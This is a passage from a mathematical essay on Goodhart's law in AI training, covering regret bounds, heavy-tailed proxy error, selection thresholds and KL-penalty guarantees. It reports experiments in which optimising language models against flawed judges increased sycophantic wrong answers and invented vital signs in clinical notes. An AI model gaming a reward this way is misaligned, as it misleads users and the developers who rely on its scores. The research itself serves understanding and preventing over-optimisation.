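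What developers ultimately care about is regret, the amount of target value that the chosen policy gives up compared with some better policy $\pi^*$. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policy with the highest average proxy value. Because $\hat{\pi}$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the proxy, and $V = U - X$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[V] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[X] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[X].$$

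Regret is thus at most the overestimate of the chosen policy $\hat{\pi}$ plus the underestimate of the better policy $\pi^*$. The coverage bound applies to both terms, but their coverage coefficients can be very different, because the reference policy may often produce the answers $\pi^*$ would give and rarely those $\hat{\pi}$ gives.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. A single-policy guarantee needs good coverage only of the policy one wants to match. Methods usually obtain it through pessimism, marking down options whose value the data leave uncertain. An all-policy guarantee is weaker because it needs good coverage of every policy the optimiser might choose. Methods that simply maximise the learned reward typically have only the all-policy guarantee, and the paper argues that adding a KL penalty does not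 generally provide the single-policy one.

### When a low average error permits high regret

Pessimism can mean missing good answers, and in some cases no method can do well. Suppose ordinary answers are worth 0.5, and the reference policy gives an unusual kind of answer once in 10,000 times. The proxy scores both kinds at 0.5. The unusual answers are either all worth 1 or all worth 0, and neither the proxy nor the reference policy provides any evidence of which. In either case, the proxy's root mean squared error over the reference policy's answers is only 0.005.

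A method that avoids the unusual answers loses 0.5 if they are worth 1, and a method that always gives them loses 0.5 if they are worth 0. Mixing the two kinds evenly loses 0.25 in either case, and no method can guarantee a smaller loss. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general result of this type for methods that choose among a language model's answers with an imperfect reward model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root mean squared error under the reference policy. For any method and any coverage level $C^*$ of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there is a pair of true reward and reward model with that error for which the regret is at least

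$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C^*}\,\varepsilon.$$

The better policy in the comparison has a coverage coefficient of at most $C^*$. With an error of 0.01 and $C^* = 10{,}000$, the regret is at least 0.25. Halving the error halves this minimum, but then quadrupling $C^*$ raises it back to 0.25. A more accurate proxy therefore lowers the minimum regret for a given $C^*$, but regret can still be high despite a low average error if the best answers are rare enough.

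A KL penalty changes the calculation because it limits how much more likely an outcome can become. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret for this case. They count the penalty as part of the objective and compare the policy trained on the proxy with the policy that the same penalty would produce if one could train on the target itself. With the penalty's price written as $\beta$ and the error measured under the reference policy, the bound is

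$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{M}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(X).$$

Here $M$ is the largest factor by which any policy interpolating between those two raises the probability of an outcome. If the proxy and the target both lie between 0 and 1, $M$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, an error with a standard deviation of 0.27 is then small enough to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same guarantee requires a standard deviation below 0.001. A low average error is therefore enough when the penalty is strong, but the accuracy needed for the guarantee rises roughly exponentially as the penalty weakens.

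Collecting more data from the same distribution may not help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, a 2022 paper on learning from fixed data, gives a counterexample in which a learner chooses between two actions that are equally good if it acts well afterwards. One of them can lead to a state where the data do not cover the available actions. Even with infinite data, an unregularised algorithm cannot distinguish between the two, so it may enter that state and then choose a very bad action.

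For language models, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes over-optimisation as this kind of shift. A reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers is an inconsistent estimate under the updated policy, meaning it does not converge to the right parameters no matter how many of those answers developers collect. In the same way, measuring more men of ordinary height would not have helped the scout judge Wadlow.

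### Are these only worst cases?

One objection is that the errors in these examples were chosen to do as much damage as possible. The lower bound shows that a bad pair of reward functions exists, not that developers are likely to end up with one. Huang, Block and colleagues say their bounds may be conservative, because mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality. It is also hard to see why a real proxy would go wrong only for candidates within a thousandth of a standard deviation of the average.

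The jointly normal case of Majka and El-Mhamdi shows that dependence between target and error does not cause failure by itself either. The narrow-window example also needs the error to have a larger spread than the target. If the error's standard deviation inside the window were 0.5 instead of 2, a very high score would almost always come from a high target, and harder selection would keep helping.

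Even where the example fails, the overestimate is far below the worst case. When selection keeps one outcome in 34,000, the coverage bound allows an average overestimate of about 10.5, but the actual figure is about 2.5. The gap arises because the bound uses only the mean squared error, so it must hold even if all of the error is concentrated in the selected outcomes, and normally distributed error is spread too evenly for that to happen.

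Optimisation can find errors that nobody placed deliberately. The optimizer's curse applies to rare regions as it does to single candidates. If a thousand rare regions are about equally good and the proxy's errors in them are independent, an optimiser that can reach them all will pick the one the proxy overrates most. The space of possible texts is so large that it probably contains many such regions, and a reward model is likely to be least accurate where it has seen the fewest examples. A learned proxy's errors therefore tend to be large in the regions that count least in an average over the reference distribution. However, these errors need not be independent, and a model that generalises well may have only small errors in rare regions.

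An experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues provides some evidence that the problem arises with language models. A model answered trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and it could choose only the correct answer or the user's. It chose wrongly 3.1% of the time. The researchers calculated that optimising the model against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user would raise the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge on 256 answers drawn from the original model left the error rate above 33%, because about 97% of those answers were already correct. Since the researchers had told the judge to reward agreement, the experiment shows how a rare error can spread, but not how often such errors occur.

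Their second experiment is closer to ordinary practice. A model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge's rubric rewarded documented vital signs, such as blood pressure, so it overrated notes with invented ones. The researchers labelled eight notes from the original model, had another model rewrite the rubric using them, and trained against the revised judge. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. Completeness improved, but overall quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to a stronger language model used in place of physicians. At a rate of 1.6%, a sample of only eight notes has an 88% chance of including none with three or more invented vital signs. Still, this is better evidence against the objection than the trivia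 experiment, because nobody designed the judge to reward fabrication.

Kwa and colleagues also suspect that dependent errors matter in practice. The open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, and light-tailed error that is independent of the target should not cause over-optimisation. Yet Gao and colleagues had observed over-optimisation with their reward models. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains the discrepancy, perhaps because people dislike the same features that produce a large error. They also mention other possibilities, including that the reward models in the earlier study had heavy-tailed errors.

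*Take Goodhart Seriously* goes further and argues that, for general-purpose AI, continued optimisation plausibly lowers the target by default. It reasons that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions a proxy leaves unconstrained, so the error's tail is unlikely to be thinner than the target's. This is a reason for concern but weak support for a default, because the number of unconstrained dimensions does not determine how large or common the errors along them will be. The paper's claim that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance has better support. In the narrow-window example, someone who stopped at one outcome in 710 would have seen the average target rise at every step, with little reason to expect a peak at one in 2,800.

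The danger also depends on how much optimisation the task needs. Huang, Block and colleagues cite work in which language models produce good answers often enough for sampling to improve results on standard tasks. If a model gives an excellent answer once in 100 attempts, 300 attempts will include at least one about 95% of the time, and the proxy only has to rank those 300 answers well. If excellent answers appear once in a million attempts, a search long enough to find one is also likely to find any proxy errors that are equally rare.

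## What happens when the error is independent of the target but heavy-tailed?

Suppose a scout wants the tallest man in a database, and the typists who filled it in occasionally hit the wrong key. An entry of 2.10 m probably belongs to a tall man, but an entry of 7.10 m is certainly a typing mistake. Because typists make mistakes with short men as often as with tall ones, the man it describes is probably of average height. A scout who takes the tallest entry may do no better than by picking a name at random.

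Unlike the errors in the narrow-window example, the typists' errors don't depend on the target. They do damage because errors of several metres, though rare, are far more common than men several metres taller than average.

In 2023, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa worked out when this happens in a LessWrong post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, and proved their results in a follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. The results later became Theorems 5 and 6 of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, whose first four theorems concern KL divergence. Theorems 5 and 6 concern selection above a threshold, which keeps every outcome whose proxy value is at least $t$, as $t$ grows.

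### The two theorems

Both theorems assume that $X$ and $V$ are independent and that $V$ has a finite mean. Theorem 5 gives conditions under which selection fails completely. The error must be subexponential, which means that for two independent draws of it

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}\frac{\Pr(X_1+X_2>x)}{\Pr(X_1>x)}=2.$$

This condition formalizes the intuition that a large sum usually comes from one extreme value, because the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds a high level is about twice the chance for a single draw. It is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. Power laws, lognormal distributions, and tails that fall like $e^{-x^a}$ with $a$ between 0 and 1 all satisfy it.

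The target's tail must also be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. That is, for some $p > 1$,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{t^p\,\Pr(V>t)}{\Pr(X>t)}=0.$$

The conclusion is that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid U\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V].$$

However high the selected outcomes score, their average target value ends up where it was before anyone selected.

Theorem 6 gives conditions for success. The target must have no upper limit, and the error's tail must fall so fast that

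$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\Pr(X>t+1)}{\Pr(X>t)}=0.$$

Normal errors satisfy this. The average target value of the selected outcomes then grows without limit. The theorem puts no condition on the target's tail, which can be much lighter than the error's.

An exponential error satisfies neither theorem, because its tail probability shrinks by the same factor with each extra unit. The result lies between the two. If the target is normal with variance 1 and the error is exponential with standard deviation $s$, the average target rises towards a ceiling of $1/s$. A closer proxy raises this ceiling, which is 2 at a correlation of 0.89 and 10 at 0.995.

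### Why a huge error is the likelier explanation

An outcome with target value $v$ needs an error of at least $t - v$ to pass a threshold of $t$. Better outcomes need smaller errors, so they always have an advantage. The size of this advantage at high thresholds is what matters.

If the error exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, an outcome worth 2 is about twice as likely to pass a threshold of 10 as an outcome worth 0, because it needs an error of 8 instead of 10. It is only 6% more likely to pass a threshold of 100 and 0.6% more likely to pass a threshold of 1,000, so high thresholds hardly distinguish between the two. With a standard normal error, by contrast, the better outcome is about 80 million times as likely to pass a threshold of 10.

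Kwa and colleagues use this to prove Theorem 5 by dividing the possible values of $V$ into four regions. The boundaries depend on a function $h(t)$ that grows slowly but without limit.

- Between $-h(t)$ and $h(t)$, the error's tail is so flat that every value of $V$ has nearly the same chance of passing. Selection leaves the distribution of $V$ in this region almost unchanged, and nearly all of its probability is here.
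- Below $-h(t)$, outcomes are rare to begin with, and they need even larger errors.
- Between $h(t)$ and $t-h(t)$, both the target and the error would have to be fairly large. For a subexponential error, this is much less likely than one enormous error.
- Above $t-h(t)$, the target accounts for almost the whole score by itself. Its lighter tail makes this so rare that even such high values add almost nothing to the average.

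Only the first region matters in the limit, and there the average target is the ordinary one.

The proof of Theorem 6 uses the same comparison, between outcomes worth less than some level $c$ and those worth more than $c+1$. To be selected, the first group needs errors at least one unit larger, and the theorem's condition makes that extra unit vanishingly unlikely as $t$ grows. For large $t$, almost all selected outcomes are therefore worth more than $c$, whatever the value of $c$.

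A simulation by Kwa and colleagues shows how early the target can start to fall. They gave the target twice the standard deviation of the error, which makes the correlation between proxy and target about 0.89, and ran best-of-n with n up to 65,536. With normal error, the target kept rising. They also tried three heavy-tailed errors (one lognormal and two Student-t distributions, which have power-law tails), each with two kinds of target. In five of the six combinations, the target began to fall when n was somewhere around 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, which paired the lighter-tailed Student-t error with the heavier-tailed target, the decline came much later. With Lévy-distributed error, which is so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, the target never rose noticeably.

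### Four combinations of target and error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same question by looking at the correlation between proxy and target among the top fraction α of outcomes. They call the Goodhart effect weak if this correlation falls to about zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong if it becomes negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

In the simplest case, the target is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. The average target of the selected outcomes rises until the threshold reaches 1, the highest value the target can take. Above that, an outcome can pass only if the error makes up the difference. An exponential error is memoryless, meaning that once it exceeds a given level, its expected excess is the same whatever that level is. Raising the threshold further therefore doesn't change the mix of selected outcomes, and their average target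 stays constant rather than falling.

When target and error are both normal, the correlation falls to zero very slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that it stays clearly positive as long as α is larger than about $e^{-1/(2\varepsilon^2)}$, where ε is again the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the target's. This threshold is 12% at an overall correlation of 0.9 and about one in 50 billion at 0.99. The target keeps rising even when α is below that threshold, as the formulas for jointly normal variables show.

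If the target is still uniform but the error follows a power law, worse outcomes can tend to get higher scores among those selected. Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability proportional to $x^{-3}$, so that errors of at least $x$ average $1.5x$. With a threshold of 10, an outcome worth 0 needs an error of at least 10, and if selected it scores 15 on average. An outcome worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and if selected it scores 13.5 + 1 = 14.5 on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that for tails of about this weight, the correlation between score and target among the selected outcomes can drop to around −0.5, even when the error is very small overall. With still harder selection, the correlation returns towards zero and the average target falls back to ½.

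In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's last case, both the target and the error have power-law tails. The target exceeds $x$ with probability proportional to $x^{-a}$, and the error does so with probability proportional to $x^{-k}$. If $a$ is smaller than $k$, the target has the heavier tail, so high scores come from high targets and the correlation among the top outcomes approaches 1. If $a$ is larger than $k$, they conclude that the correlation becomes negative.

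That conclusion needs a correction when $a$ exceeds $k$ by less than 1. A constant in their formula, which they describe as positive, is negative in this range, so the correlation stays positive. When $a = 3.5$ and $k = 3$, for example, the share of selected outcomes with a very high target shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ as the threshold $t$ rises, but each has a target value of at least about $t$, so their contribution to the average grows like $\sqrt{t}$. The average target therefore rises without limit, even though almost every selected outcome scores high because of error. Theorem 5 requires more than a linear difference between the tails for the same reason.

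Majka and El-Mhamdi use "weak" and "strong" differently. They look mainly at the average target instead of the correlation. They call an effect weak if the average stays below the target's maximum, and strong if it falls to the target's minimum. The last column of the table applies their definitions to these cases.

| Target | Error | Average target under ever harder selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
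|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Exponential | Rises, then stays level | Weak | Weak |
| Normal | Normal | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Uniform | Power law | Rises, then returns to its starting value | Strong | Weak |
| Power law | Power law, lighter tail | Rises without limit | None | None |
| Power law | Power law, tail heavier by more than a linear factor | Rises, then returns to its starting value | Strong | Weak |

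Majka and El-Mhamdi's own example of a strong effect has an error that depends on the target. The target is exponential with mean 1, so its minimum is 0. The error follows a power law, and the worse an outcome is, the larger its error tends to be. Selecting for a high proxy then means selecting for a target close to zero. For a threshold $m$ they find

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U>m]\;\sim\;\left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1},$$

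where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and $b-1$ is the exponent of the error's tail. A larger $b$ means a lighter tail and, surprisingly, a faster fall. With $\eta = 1$ and a threshold of 100, the average target is one millionth if the tail exponent is 3 and one hundred-millionth if it is 4.

The result is no longer surprising if we fix the share of outcomes kept instead of the threshold. The share of outcomes above $m$ is also about $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, so the top one in a million has an average target of about one millionth whatever the exponent. A lighter tail makes a score of 100 rarer, so reaching it takes more selection. The error here is heavy-tailed for every $b$. The example therefore shows that making a power-law tail lighter doesn't help against this kind of dependence, but it doesn't show that a lighter tail makes a given amount of selection more harmful.

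### What a smaller error buys

A closer proxy has a smaller error, but the error can have the same kind of tail. If $X$ follows a power law, so does $X/10$, with the same exponent. Theorem 5 depends on the shape of the tail, not the size of the error, so its limit is the same whether the proxy's correlation with the target is 0.9 or 0.999.

The uniform target shows this exactly. Let the error exceed $x$ with probability $(\eta/x)^3$ for $x$ of at least $\eta$, so that $\eta$ sets its size. Integrating over the target's values gives, for any threshold $m$ of at least $1+\eta$,

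$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U>m]=\frac{m}{2m-1}.$$

The average target among high-scoring outcomes doesn't depend on the size of the error. It is ⅔ for outcomes that score above 2 and 0.53 for those that score above 10. The size of the error does affect how many outcomes score that high. The share above a given threshold is proportional to $\eta^3$, so halving the error cuts that share to an eighth.

The next table shows what this means for someone who keeps a fixed share of outcomes. Without selection the average target is 0.5.

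| Correlation | Best share to keep | Average target at that share | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in a million | Top 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 4% | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0.999 | 1.3% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

A closer proxy is better in every column. The improvement is large for someone who keeps one outcome in a thousand, but almost nothing with a billion candidates. Under severe selection, a proxy with normal error would do much better, even with a correlation of only 0.9. Its top one in a million would have an average target of 0.97, compared with 0.66 for the power-law proxy with a correlation of 0.999.

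El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for when the trouble starts. They warn that it can be counterproductive to keep a share of outcomes smaller than

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1},$$

which is the ratio ε again. The rule gives about 48% at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. To keep only the top 1% safely, one would need a correlation of 0.99995.

These numbers are too pessimistic even for the uniform target, from which the rule was derived. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take the variance of a uniform target between 0 and 1 to be 1, but it is 1/12. With the correct variance and exponential error, the target stops rising at about 14% for a correlation of 0.9 and 4% for 0.99, and keeping the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.9994. The turning points in the table are close to these.

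For other targets the rule can be wrong by several orders of magnitude. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with two power laws, ε is 1/256, so the rule predicts trouble at the top 1 in 256, but they find a strong effect only at around the top 1 in 4 million. The target's tail has an exponent of 6 and the error's has an exponent of 2.5, and a high score is more likely to come from the target until the threshold reaches about 14, where the two tails cross. If the error is halved, they cross at a selection about 20 times as severe. When the target is uniform, the same halving changes the best share by a factor of only about two. A closer proxy therefore extends the useful range of selection much more when very good outcomes exist.

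How heavy the tail is also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not analyse lognormal error mathematically, but their calculations for a uniform target, which they caution may be unreliable, suggest that the average target rises, falls and then rises again. By Theorem 5, the average must eventually return to ½, since lognormal error is subexponential. With the error they used, whose standard deviation is 0.25, this return is too slow to matter in practice: keeping one outcome in $10^{25}$ still leaves an average of about 0.75, even though the proxy's correlation with the target is only 0.76. Power-law error is also heavy-tailed, so knowing that an error is heavy-tailed is not enough to tell whether practical levels of selection will bring the average close to its limit.

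Shrinking the error does change the limit in one case. In an example from *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the target and the error both have densities proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$. If they are equally spread out, a very high score is equally likely to come almost entirely from the target or almost entirely from the error. If the error is twice as spread out, the average target returns to its starting value in the limit. By symmetry, if the target is more spread out, the average error returns to its starting value and the average target grows without limit. With tails of this shape, raising the correlation between proxy and target from below 0.71 to above it turns complete failure into success. This doesn't happen with power laws, because rescaling a power law only multiplies its tail by a constant.

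Only some ways of improving a proxy change the tail of its error. One reader of the post suggested averaging many independent evaluations, since averages tend towards a normal distribution. For power-law errors this holds only near the centre. Far out, one enormous error still dominates the average. Suppose three typists enter each man's height independently, and each makes an error above some large size once in a million entries. If the tail exponent is 3, the average of their three entries is off by that much about once in 9 million. The median is off by that much only if at least two typists make such an error in the same direction, which happens about once in 330 billion. Taking the median doubles the tail exponent from 3 to 6, while averaging leaves it at 3. The calculation assumes the typists' errors are independent, but as the same reader pointed out, human raters tend to make the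 same errors.

### Regressional in cause, extremal in severity

Thomas and Kwa classify this failure as regressional. Its cause fits the definition because selecting for a high proxy selects for high error, and the error has the same distribution for every outcome. Unlike in the example of Wadlow's disease, there is no boundary beyond which the proxy measures something else.

Yet to the scout, it looks like an extremal failure. At ordinary scores, a higher score goes with a higher target, and a straight line may describe the relationship well. At very high scores, the expected target falls as the score rises, but a scout who has seen only ordinary scores has no way of knowing this. Manheim and Garrabrant's model insufficiency describes the same experience.

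The classification matters because *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends a closer proxy only for regressional failures. For extremal failures it recommends avoiding extreme proxy values, which works better here. In the table, keeping the top 11% by a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 gives an average target of 0.89, while keeping the top one in a million by a proxy with a correlation of 0.999 gives 0.66. Whether a closer proxy will help depends on the tails and how hard the selection is, as well as the cause of the failure.

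How severe the failure is depends on the starting point. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to the word "catastrophic", because an outcome as bad as not having optimised at all is not very bad. When the error is independent of the target, the average outcome can't be worse than that. For any fixed value $x$ of the error, selection keeps the outcomes with $V \ge t-x$, and removing the lowest values of $V$ can't reduce the average. The authors replied that they had meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill when it learns another. They added that if alignment training produces no more value than its starting point, the model is no more aligned than before, which a developer would count as a bad result. The objection is mathematically correct, but the reply is also fair, because the purpose of optimising is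 to improve on the starting point.

### Is independence the right assumption?

The more serious objection is that real errors are not independent. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* called the assumption implausible, because people worry about Goodhart's law precisely where a proxy behaves differently in different domains. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces. An expert can usually judge a research proposal well, unless it contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Another commenter thought catastrophic failure was much more likely to come from dependent error than from independent, heavy-tailed error.

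The authors largely agree. In their post, they call independence a really strong assumption that real cases violate, partly because more complicated plans are likely to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate. In their reply to the comment on "catastrophic", they say they consider extremal Goodhart more important overall, but wanted to show how bad outcomes can arise even without dependence.

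When the error depends on the target, selection can also make the target worse than it was at the start, which cannot happen with independent error. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* includes an example in which the error averages zero at every value of the target. Good outcomes have no error. An outcome with a negative value $v$ has an error of either $v^2-v$ or minus that amount, with equal probability, and in the first case its proxy value is $v^2$. An outcome worth −10 therefore has an even chance of scoring 100. Because the target has exponential tails, outcomes worth −10 or less are far more common than outcomes worth 100 or more, so nearly everything that scores above 100 is worth −10 or less. As selection gets stronger, the average target value falls without limit.

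The errors in that example are enormous for bad outcomes, which a careful developer might notice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a version that is harder to detect. The error has mean zero and the same small variance at every value of the target, so the correlation between proxy and target can be arbitrarily close to 1. But the error's tail is slightly heavier for worse outcomes, and under hard enough selection this also drives the average target to minus infinity.

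El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a less artificial example, in which an algorithm recommends content to a simulated user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy predicts the user's satisfaction but underestimates how strongly their tastes shift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, and its error looked heavy-tailed. The version with the best proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score of any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider this compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. They suggest that feedback between an algorithm and its users may be a common source of heavy-tailed error, which the example makes plausible but cannot establish.

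Another objection is that the target may not be light-tailed, even if the error is independent of it. If a few research plans or companies are worth thousands of times as much as ordinary ones, the target also has a heavy tail, and Theorem 5 may not apply. Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that they don't know which kind of tail real targets have, and conclude that the safe course is to make the error light-tailed. In a later exchange, a reader expected both tails to be extremely heavy, and about equally heavy. One of the two replied that he expected the error's tail to be heavier by default, because Goodhart's law is so common in practice and systems that exploit their reward often reach very high values. This is weak evidence that independent error has the heavier tail. Systems that exploit their reward show that large errors exist, but not that such errors are more common than equally large successes,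 and dependence between error and target would explain the same observations.

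## When does a KL penalty keep optimisation safe?

Selection above a threshold does not penalise rare outcomes. Developers who train language models usually do add such a penalty, the KL penalty, hoping to keep the model among outputs that the reward model scores accurately. The tail of the error again determines whether this protects the target. If the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy score can become arbitrarily high while the policy barely changes.

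### The policy that the penalty favours

The policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ reweights the reference policy by $e^{U/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{U(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{U/\beta}\right].$$

To check that no other policy does better, take logarithms, which gives $U=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)+\beta\log Z$, and put this in place of $U$ in the objective. For any policy $\pi$,

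$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

KL divergence is zero between identical distributions and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$, provided $Z$ is finite. As Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, a hard cap on KL gives a policy of the same form, with $\beta$ set so that the policy's KL divergence equals the cap.

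The result is very sensitive to $\beta$. With the judge that overrated bad answers, the best policy gives bad answers 96% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ but 0.27% of the time at $\beta=1$.

Now suppose the error $X$ is independent of the target $V$. Because $e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, the new policy reweights $V$ and $X$ separately, and they stay independent. The target therefore has the same distribution as if the developer had trained on $V$ itself at the same $\beta$. The error only adds to the policy's KL divergence, which is now the sum of one part for $V$ and one part for $X$.

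At a fixed $\beta$, removing independent error from the proxy does not change the target value the policy reaches, but it lets the policy stay closer to the reference policy.

With normal distributions we can say how much closer. Measure $V$ and $X$ from their reference averages again. Reweighting by $e^{V/\beta}$ raises the mean of $V$ by $\sigma_V^2/\beta$ and leaves its spread unchanged, and in the same way the mean of $U$ rises by $\sigma_U^2/\beta$. Shifting a normal distribution by $m$ costs $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats. The policy's probability ratios depend only on $U$, so its KL divergence is that of $U$, or $\sigma_U^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

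$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]=\rho\,\sigma_V\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)}.$$

The gain is proportional to the correlation, as with best-of-n. The formula also holds when $V$ and $X$ are dependent but jointly normal.

Raising the target by two standard deviations takes 2 nats of KL divergence with a perfect proxy, 2.5 nats with a correlation of 0.9 and 8 nats with a correlation of 0.5. With independent error, the share of the KL divergence that goes into raising the target is $\rho^2$, so at a correlation of 0.5 three quarters of it only raises the error. At a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, best-of-1,000 raises the target by $3.24\rho$ standard deviations, slightly less than the optimal policy's $3.44\rho$.

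### Light tails limit what KL can buy

The identity for the objective also yields an upper limit. Since $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ is never negative, the objective never exceeds $\beta\log Z$. This holds for any quantity in place of $U$ and any positive number in place of $\beta$, whatever the developer actually trained on. Putting in the target, and writing $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]\;\le\;\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\lambda V}\right]}{\lambda}.$$

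This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, and it proves Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues. If the target is light-tailed, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda V}]$ is finite for some positive $\lambda$, so a policy within a given KL divergence can raise the target's average by only a limited amount.

The limit also goes to zero as the KL divergence does. When $V$ has mean zero, $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda V}]$ vanishes faster than $\lambda$ as $\lambda \to 0$, so setting $\lambda$ to the square root of the KL divergence makes both terms on the right go to zero.

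Kwa and colleagues make the slightly stronger claim that the average target returns to its reference value as the divergence goes to zero. This requires very bad outcomes to be light-tailed too, so that the same argument works for $-V$. If they are heavy-tailed, a policy close to the reference can have a far lower average target.

The bound takes a simple form for quantities whose tails are no heavier than normal ones. Call $V$ sub-Gaussian with constant $s$ if, measured from its mean, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda V}]\le e^{\lambda^2s^2/2}$ for every $\lambda$. For a normal distribution, $s$ is the standard deviation. Choosing the best $\lambda$ then gives the bound that Mroueh derives for rewards:

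$$\left|\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V]\right|\;\le\;s\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)}.$$

A normal target optimised with a perfect proxy reaches this limit exactly. Mroueh stresses that a better algorithm cannot exceed the limit, because it depends only on the tails under the reference policy. For best-of-n, one can replace the divergence with $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which Mroueh shows is an upper bound on the divergence under fairly general conditions. The true divergence can be lower when outcomes tie.

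Heavier tails allow a larger gain for the same KL divergence. If the target is exponential with standard deviation 1, 10 nats can raise its average by as much as 12.6, compared with 4.5 for a normal target. Mroueh suggests that developers could raise the ceiling on reward by finding a reference model whose rewards have such tails. This would help if the target had the heavier tail, but if the error had it, the higher ceiling would mostly allow a larger overestimate.

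The bound applies to the error as well, and there it doesn't require independence. If $X$ is sub-Gaussian with constant $s$, no policy can raise its average by more than $s\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Suppose the proxy is normal under the reference policy. Its own average rises by exactly $\sigma_U\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ under the optimal policy, so the target must gain at least

$$(\sigma_U-s)\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)}.$$

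Optimising a proxy with $s$ below $\sigma_U$ therefore keeps improving the target, however the proxy's error depends on the target. But a small $s$ is a stronger requirement than a small average error. In the narrow-window example, the correlation was 0.998 and the error had a standard deviation of 0.057. The error's constant $s$ is still 2, because it has to cover the large errors inside the window.

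Mroueh also offers an explanation of over-optimisation, based on the assumption that the proxy overestimates the target by an amount that grows at least in proportion to KL divergence, at some rate $\delta$. The overestimate is measured over the outputs of a policy trained on the true target, using an exponential average that gives large errors extra weight. Mroueh then bounds the gain in the target by a square-root term minus $\delta$ times the KL divergence of the policy trained on the target. This bound rises and then falls, like the curves of Gao and colleagues. However, the result depends heavily on the assumption. With independent normal error, the overestimate grows only like the square root of the divergence, so no fixed $\delta$ is small enough to satisfy the assumption at every $\beta$, and the target never falls.

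### A heavy tail makes large errors cheap

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues is the counterpart for heavy tails. Given a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, for any target mean and any positive limit on KL divergence from the original, there is another distribution that reaches the target and stays within the limit.

The proof constructs one. Let the error exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, for $t$ of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outcomes and average 1,500. Give them a total probability of 0.01 instead, and scale everything else down slightly. The average error rises by about 15, and the cost is

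$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{1-10^{-9}}=0.161-0.010=0.151\text{ nats}.$$

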